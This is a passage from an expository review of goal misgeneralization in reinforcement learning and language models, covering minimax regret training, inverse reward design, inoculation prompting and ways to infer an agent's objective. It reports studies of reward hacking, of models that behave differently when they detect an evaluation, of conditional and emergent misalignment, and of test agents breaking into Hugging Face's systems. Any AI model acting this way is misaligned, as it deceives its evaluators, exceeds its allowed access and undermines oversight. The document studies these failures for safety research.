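|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, heads for the end | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Clumsy, heads for the coin | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ordinary training favours the skilled agent, while minimax regret favours the clumsy one.

Having the adversary maximise regret rather than minimise return matters because a return-minimising adversary could choose levels where a wall seals off the coin. Every policy earns 0 on such a level, so the agent has nothing to learn. Its regret there is also 0, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to pick that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case return can leave goal misgeneralization in place.

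Their Theorem 2 gives the guarantee. If a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve, then its return under the intended objective is within ε of the best possible on every later mix of levels. The proof is short. The theorem assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on all of them, and the smallest achievable value of the largest regret is 0. Therefore

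regret in the new setting ≤ largest regret over all mixes ≤ 0 + ε.

Under Theorem 1, a policy within 0.01 of the best average training return can lose more than 0.72 of its return later, but a policy within 0.01 of the minimax optimum loses at most 0.01. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels is within ε of the minimax optimum.

The comparison makes minimax regret look slightly better than it is, because the same ε is much harder to reach under that objective. An agent can come within 0.01 of the optimum on average while failing completely on a few difficult levels, but it has to play almost perfectly on every level to bring its largest regret down to 0.01.

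The theorem also assumes that the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels and that the agent can train on them. If no available level has the coin away from the wall, the adversary cannot produce a distinguishing level. The reward must also be correct on those levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit is doubtful, since designers often make mistakes about unusual cases. An adversary that seeks out unusual cases would then concentrate training on the levels where the reward is least reliable.

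The guarantee is weaker for agents that cannot tell which level they are in. For example, two levels might look identical but have the treasure behind the left door in one and behind the right door in the other, with time to open only one door. No policy can bring its largest regret below 0.5, because the adversary can always return to this pair. Minimax regret training then need not reduce regret below 0.5 on any other level, even where the agent could easily do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the rule to go on to minimise regret on the remaining levels would address this.

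### How well the adversaries worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two existing methods that approximate the minimax objective. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the ordinary mix and keeps a store of those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to stored levels, so one useful level can produce many similar ones.

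Both need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best achievable return. That return is usually unknown, so the practical estimator substitutes the highest return the agent has obtained on that level. For comparison, the researchers also used an exact estimator that solves each maze with a graph algorithm.

In the world with cheese in the corner, where domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels, every adversarial method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. These methods trained the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than the ordinary mix would have. ACCEL with exact regret did best, avoiding the failure in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At zero, the main version had no distinguishing levels to train on, because its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL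 prevented the failure even at zero.

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than domain randomization. Ordinary levels there have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, an agent rarely earns a high return on a distinguishing level by chance. Suppose it could open all three chests but has never opened more than one, and now averages one. The practical estimator puts its regret at 1 − 1 = 0, but the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. On an ordinary level where the agent once opened three chests and now averages 2.5, the estimate is 0.5. The adversary therefore chooses the ordinary level, and ACCEL makes more like it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this is why ACCEL, the more flexible method, did worse than prioritized level replay.

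The problem goes beyond this game. An estimator that relies on the agent's own best results can't detect a loss if the agent has never done the right thing, even by accident, and an agent that consistently pursues a proxy is the least likely to have done so. The exact estimator avoids this only because someone could write a program that solves the maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that adversaries built from learning systems will improve as those systems do. That seems plausible for finding levels, but better adversaries would not make the reward on those levels any more accurate.

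### When the reward may be wrong on new levels

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start from the possibility that a reward function is wrong outside the situations its designer had in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is no lava, and her reward function gives lava no penalty. A robot that takes this reward function literally will drive straight through lava if it later meets lava on its way to the target.

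Their method treats the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she was likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it produces is good, by her true standards, in the training environment. In symbols, with w̃ for the weights she wrote and w* for the true ones,

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where a larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns the written weights into probabilities for the true ones. Training contained no lava, so the true weight of lava has no effect on the expected reward of any behaviour there. It cancels out of the calculation, and the robot ends up exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before it read Alice's reward function.

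Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 plus the unknown weight of lava, a detour is worth 8, and the weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The direct route is worth 10 on average, so a robot that maximises the average still takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk aversion. A robot that compares worst cases takes the detour, because the direct route could be worth 0 while the detour is worth 8. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to add this caution, such as taking the worst case for each state or for the whole trajectory.

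The method also handles correlated features. In one test world, two sensors always identify the same squares as targets during training, and the written reward uses only one of the sensors. Later, that sensor classifies some squares as targets while the other classifies them as grass. The literal robot goes to those squares, while the cautious one goes to a target that both sensors identify.

Calculating these probabilities exactly is impractical, because it requires working out the best behaviour for every reward function Alice might have written. The robot can approximate them by working out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treating that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and applying IRL. The ambiguity of IRL is useful here because it reveals which parts of the reward function Alice's tests never checked. In the experiments, the cautious robot did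 substantially better than the literal one, even in worlds where the designer had built no feature for detecting lava.

Inverse reward design uses one extra piece of information, which environments the designer had in mind, but it does not determine whether lava is bad. A robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will also avoid harmless or useful things. If a CoinRun level has the coin in one place and the wall in another, caution alone does not determine which the agent should go to. The method is also designed for a robot that plans with an explicit reward function, whereas a network trained on levels that always had the coin at the end does not use one to choose its actions.

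### Asking which objective was meant

Another approach is to learn several rules that fit the training data and then ask a person to choose among them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a supervised learning method called Diversify and Disambiguate, which trains one model with several outputs. All the outputs must fit the training examples, and a penalty discourages them from agreeing on a second, unlabelled set of examples. If the unlabelled set contains examples where two features suggest different labels, different outputs can come to rely on different features.

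Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, for 50 steps each and without reward. ACE compared images from these new levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.

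The system can then show a person one typical picture for each of the two candidate rewards and ask which is right, which provides one bit of information. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. Another version maximises the average of the two candidates without asking anyone. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved.

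| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.7% |

An agent that ignores the coin still gets it more than half the time, because the coin often lies on its path. Armstrong and colleagues therefore compare gains over the first row, and ACE's gain was more than four times that of standard training. The agent trained with ACE still missed the coin on 28% of levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it produced its two candidates.

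One bit was enough because the list had two candidate objectives and one of them was right. Choosing among eight would take three yes-or-no answers, and no answer would help if the intended objective were missing from the list. The unlabelled levels matter as much as the person, because they gave the algorithm its only pictures in which the coin and the wall were apart.

An agent could also ask for help after training. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent trained in the usual way hand control to an expert for a step whenever it seemed unsure. The expert was a second agent, trained on levels where the coin had been moved. It provides the information missing from the first agent's training, but the difficulty is knowing when to ask.

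Trinh and colleagues first had the agent ask for help when its action probabilities showed little confidence. Any such help raised its score, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin. They then tried a detector for unusual observations, which did better. But an agent that asked just as often overall, at random moments, beat all the methods based on confidence and roughly matched the detector.

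To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels where the coin had been moved, to decide when the expert should take over. The helper that saw the screen called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other helper, which saw only the agent's internal representation of the screen, called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had apparently learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay. They conclude that the agent's network does not represent the coin.

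That may be too strong, since the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have. Still, training gave the agents no reason to keep track of the coin separately from the end of the level, so a misplaced coin did not register as unusual, and an agent can't ask about a difference it doesn't detect.

### Telling a language model what not to learn

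For language models, the nearest equivalent of moving some coins is to add training examples in which the two rules give different answers. In the experiment with the trading clerk, a 2% share of such examples was enough to remove most of the model's preference for the charter. But a model can apply what it learns from the added examples only in the situations they cover.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and contained poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions unrelated to recipes. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were harmful. The safe recipes had limited the unwanted behaviour to contexts involving fish or the sea without removing it,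 so an ordinary safety test would have missed it.

Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in 2025, changes the instructions that accompany the training examples but not the examples themselves. The developer adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to each prompt during training, then removes it afterwards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. The researchers also trained it on the same answers with an instruction added to every example. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, it answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

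Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish text a high probability, so training does little to increase its general tendency to use Spanish. The instruction does not make capitals more likely, so the model has to learn to use them.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran a test that is closer to CoinRun. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training set, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Training with an instruction to rate reviews higher if they mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the correlation. Instructions about an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size,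 helped much less.

Inoculation prompting needs no new examples, but the developer has to supply the missing information and so must know which feature is the wrong one. Minimax regret doesn't require that knowledge, but it needs new levels with correct rewards.

Wichers and colleagues found that instructions worked better when they made the model show the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the model had not been trained to follow instructions, and no prompt produced the behaviour beforehand. In a test on excessive agreement with the user, the method became much less effective when they replaced only the first word of the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond".

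Developers have used the method on a larger scale to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the method cut such misalignment by 75% to 90% when a model had learned to cheat on its tasks during production reinforcement learning.

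However, inoculation prompting also leaves an ambiguity. If every training example includes the instruction to speak Spanish, the data fit both "speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to", because no example shows what to do without the instruction. The method relies on the model's inductive bias to favour the narrower rule. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, and adding the instruction only to the Spanish half. The model learned from the French half what to do without the instruction, and reliably answered in French.

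The narrower rule can also be broader than the developer intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography. When asked its name in a format used in those answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model claimed to be Hitler nearly every time with the instruction and almost never without any instruction. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the claim, in up to 90% of answers in some runs and none in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger it.

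*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when they put the network into an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produced. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording alone.

Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for false answers. When they later restored the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Instructions that resembled the original or reversed its meaning no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers.

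Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they first train to produce the unwanted trait. They attach the adapter and keep its weights fixed while the model learns the main task, then remove it. This also works for behaviour that no prompt can produce, such as writing in a cipher the model has not yet learned. In nine experiments on five families of models, the adapters gave the best average trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, though the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. The simplest version left far fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, and weaker ones, but preserved less of the wanted trait. The developer needs separate examples that show the unwanted trait without the wanted one to train the adapter.

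## Finding out which objective a trained agent has

After training, the designer has a network whose objective nobody wrote down. Inferring that objective from the network's behaviour is an IRL problem, so the tester cannot distinguish between objectives that lead to the same behaviour on every tested level. The tester must also, again, assume something about how the agent turns an objective into actions.

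A tester has advantages over a psychologist with a mouse. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can freely choose an optimal agent's environments can determine its reward function, and a game-playing agent's environment is a program the tester can edit. Unlike a mouse, a network with fixed parameters does not learn from each maze. The CoinRun agents also had no memory and chose each action from the current picture, so a tester could run the same agent on two levels that differed in a single object. The tester can also read every number inside the network.

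### A wall that the agent can walk through

Moving the coin in CoinRun did not show whether an agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, because with either objective it would go past the coin to the same spot.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish the objective of reaching the wall from that of moving right. An agent whose objective was to be at the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. If its true rate of passing through were only 97%, it would do so in all 114 cases about one time in thirty.

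The test is less decisive about some versions of the wall objective. In training, the level ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had a reason to stay anywhere. If its objective was to touch the wall once, it had succeeded when it passed through, and its later movements aren't evidence against that objective or for it, whereas "move right" predicts them.

### Two outputs that fit different objectives

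The training method in these experiments produces a network with two outputs, which share the layers that process the picture. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates the agent's expected future return from the current picture. The training algorithm uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers caution that the maps alone do not rule out some influence from the coin.

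In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to lie, but the actor carried on through the wall. Someone who had inferred the agent's objective from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. The actor's choices fit "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", but neither fits "get the coin".

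The critic probably doesn't have an objective. It predicts reward, and on every training level a wall meant that a reward was near. A weather forecaster can likewise associate dark clouds with rain without liking clouds. Once training stops, the critic no longer affects what the agent does, so the finished agent's behavioural objective depends on the actor.

If training resumed on new levels, though, the critic's estimates would again influence which actions became more likely. Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch between the actor and the critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values. What the agent pursues may therefore depend on whether someone uses the network as it is or continues training it.

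### A goal or a fixed routine

An agent that always moves right may have a goal, or it may just have a habit of pressing one button. The test that Langosco and colleagues use to tell an agent with a goal from a device with a fixed rule comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. If both explanations of a recorded path start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = p(path | agent) / (p(path | agent) + p(path | device)).

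Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. They model an agent as taking a shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from some proportion of mistakes, and average over the four balloons and every possible proportion. They model a device as choosing each move from its previous move and the kind of square in front of it. These have 24 combinations, which gives more than 100 trillion fixed rules. The calculation averages over these rules too, allowing for random deviations.

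The test classified an object that ran in circles as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall. It classified an object that went straight to a balloon as an agent. It did the same for one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because even an inefficient route to a distant place is hard to explain without a goal. For 100 random moves, the test gave a 92% probability of a device, although neither the device nor the agent explanation fitted well.

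Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Its probability was about e⁻⁶⁴ under the device explanation, about e⁻⁹² for an agent that never changes its goal, and about e⁻³⁰ for an agent that sometimes does. Whether an observer concludes, with near certainty, that the object is a device or an agent therefore depends on whether the observer thinks agents can change goals. For part of the path, the object was in a corridor that led to more than one balloon, and the calculation could not determine which of them it was heading for.

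Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of path on a 20 × 20 grid, treating every open square as a possible goal. The middle columns of the table give the negative logarithm of the path's probability under each explanation, so a lower number means a better explanation. If one explanation's number is 15 lower than another's, the path is about three million times as probable under it.

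| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test distinguishes the policy that has lost its skill from the other three, but not the agent with the wrong goal from the one with the right goal, since both are agents. To tell those two apart, the tester has to look at the return or use the same calculation to find which square best explains the path.

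A program, not a trained network, generated these paths by rules that imitated each kind of success or failure, and the list of possible objectives always included the right one. The result shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. Langosco and colleagues mention that weights for the possible objectives are difficult to choose, that the method takes a lot of computation, and that a system made up of several agents does not fit naturally into either category.

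The CoinRun agent might be a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues discuss a thermostat, which we can describe about equally simply as reacting to the temperature or as trying to keep a room warm. Similarly, "press right and jump over obstacles" is hardly longer than "try to get as far right as possible". However, a network can count as an agent without planning ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move directly from the board. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

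### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Researchers can check IRL on a language model by training the model on a known reward function, inferring a reward function from its answers, and comparing the two. They cannot do this with people or mice.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the usual form of RLHF, which maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If training finds the best policy for that combination, then for every answer to a given prompt

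reward = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original) + a constant for that prompt,

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose training triples the probability of one answer and halves that of another. Their rewards then differ by β ln 6, or about 1.8β. The formula leaves the constant for each prompt open, which does little harm, since a model does not choose its prompts. The units again stay unknown unless the observer knows β.

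The formula treats a whole answer as one action, so there is no unknown future value to separate from the immediate reward. It would almost fully identify the reward function if training reached the best policy, but only for prompts and answers whose probabilities the observer knows. In practice, training stops short of that policy.

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models. They then trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of five, the other four of which came from the original model. The network's scores agreed with the true reward on 84% to 88% of comparisons between answers. When they trained a new model using these scores as the reward, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the model trained on the true reward 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

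The similar behaviour shows that the inferred reward is useful, but not that it is the right one. Beigi and colleagues accept this and say they need only a reward function that explains how training changed the model. In one of their comparisons, a method that never produces a separate reward function reproduced the behaviour slightly better.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained two small models, Pythia 70M and 410M, to write less toxic text. To infer the rewards, they paired non-toxic texts from the trained model, treated as expert behaviour, with toxic texts from the original, treated as inferior. The inferred rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives 85% as the maximum. Both figures were slightly better than those of the reward model used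 in training, so the method had not simply recovered that reward model. The texts in each pair also already differed in toxicity, which made the reward much easier to infer.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller Pythia model, eight of these reward models did about equally well but gave different rewards. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They call this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task.

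Some of the differences between these reward functions may not matter. For example, a function that gives −10 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text differs only by a constant from one that gives 0 and 10. Where the differences are real, having several functions to choose from helps someone who is building a new model. But an auditor wants to know which one the existing model acts on, and can't find that out by picking one.

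### When uncertainty shrinks too easily

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep track of the possible reward functions instead of picking one. They describe each text by a fixed list of numbers from a language model and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. They start with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights, then update it with comparisons between texts from a trained model and texts from the original model. The comparisons arrive in five rounds, and the distribution narrows after each.

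They tested this on toxicity, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and on helpfulness. The inferred helpfulness reward picked the right text in about 73% of comparisons. They also trained new models on the inferred toxicity rewards. The model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off abruptly. With the rewards from later rounds, answers stayed relevant and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

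Bou and colleagues take the narrowing as evidence that the reward function is becoming identifiable. Part of the narrowing could come from their approximation, which treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. The example of the coin and the right-hand end shows how this approximation can mislead.

Suppose an observer initially gives each of the two weights a variance of 1. The two features always coincide, so the data reveal only the sum of the weights, and the variance of their difference stays at 2 however much data there is. Suppose also that the distributions are normal, and that there is enough data to reduce the variance of one weight to 0.01 if the other were known. The approximation then gives both weights a variance of 0.01, and their difference a variance of 0.02. This is a hundred times too small, and the difference determines whether the agent prefers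 the coin.

The effect of this on their results depends on how closely the features in their texts were correlated. In one comparison, the logarithm of their measure of remaining uncertainty fell from −196 to −897 while accuracy stayed about the same. They also found that the inferred reward was more uncertain for texts unlike the ones it was inferred from, with a correlation of 0.989. This is a useful warning sign for an auditor, but much of the correlation is built into the method, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the numbers in it.

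Choosing the comparisons carefully can also reduce the ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on comparisons that the current reward estimate gets wrong or scores as nearly equal, and reports better results on toxicity than earlier IRL methods. This resembles the search with gambles in which each test falls in the middle of the remaining range. But the method can only choose from the available comparisons, and some of the estimate's apparent errors may be random variation in what the model wrote.

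A more basic problem is that all these checks compare the inferred reward with the reward used in training, when the question is what the trained model pursues. If the model had misgeneralized and learned a proxy for the intended objective, a perfect IRL method would recover the proxy and appear to have failed. The proxy and the intended objective agree on texts like those in training, so a high score on such texts would not show which one the model had learned. A harder check would be to train a model on data that fit two rules, use separate tests to establish which rule it had learned, and see whether IRL could find that rule.

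### Evidence from inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Ulisse Mini and colleagues, examines the network of a maze agent from the study by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese had always been near the upper right corner. Mini and colleagues found that the agent pursued several goals, depending on the context, and that eleven channels in the network (grids of numbers laid out roughly like the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. By changing those numbers, they could partly control where the agent went.

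Changing a network's activations gives stronger evidence of what drives its actions than finding activations that track the cheese. A network can record where the cheese is without its actions depending on that record, just as the CoinRun critic's estimates did not predict what the actor would do. When Mini and colleagues altered the channels, the agent went somewhere else, so the channels must have had some effect on its choices.

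Evidence of this kind can separate objectives that fit the same behaviour on every level tried so far. Suppose two agents have always gone to cheese in the corner, but only one changes course when a tester alters the numbers in its network that represent the cheese's position. Before building a level where the cheese is elsewhere, the tester has reason to expect the agents to behave differently there. The prediction can still fail if a network relies on something else in unfamiliar mazes, or if the altered numbers also represent something the tester hasn't noticed.

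Beigi and colleagues instead look inside the network they built to imitate the reward. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the network's score. To find the features behind reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task well, they look for features that make unusually large contributions to the score on known examples of it.

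In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method picked out 22 features, which fell into groups for wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. Training against such features reduced the unwanted behaviour. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the problem to start from, so an auditor must already have some idea of what is wrong.

The network that Beigi and colleagues analyse learned only from the two models' answers. It can make a pattern in those answers easier to see, but it holds no further information about the models that wrote them. If two objectives would have produced the same answers, nothing inside that network can show which one a model has. To find out, an auditor has to examine the inside of the model itself or collect its answers to different prompts.

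The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when the model can recognise tests, because a test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, good behaviour in any finite set of tests cannot single out one objective for such a model. The model may only have learned to respond to the typical format of a test, without trying to deceive anybody.

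Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to comply with instructions when the prompt openly indicated an evaluation. The model complied perfectly on those prompts but behaved differently when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Because the training was designed to produce this behaviour, the result shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training leads to one. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification needs information beyond a model's inputs and outputs. This argument supports the need for internal evidence, but leaves open whether present methods can supply enough of it.

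### Rival motives in a real investigation

In August 2026, investigators had to weigh two possible motives after agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents might have wanted the answers to their test, or they might have wanted to know how the program that scored them worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer.

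Either motive could lead an agent to the same computer. An agent's written reasoning may help to distinguish the two motives, but it is also model output, and it does not always match what the model does. In the experiment where the correct answer was always option A, some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway.

Investigators could get better evidence by running copies of the agents in a new, closed simulation, giving them a full explanation of the scorer but keeping the answers secret. An agent would then still have a reason to break in if it wanted the answers, but not if it wanted only to understand the scorer.
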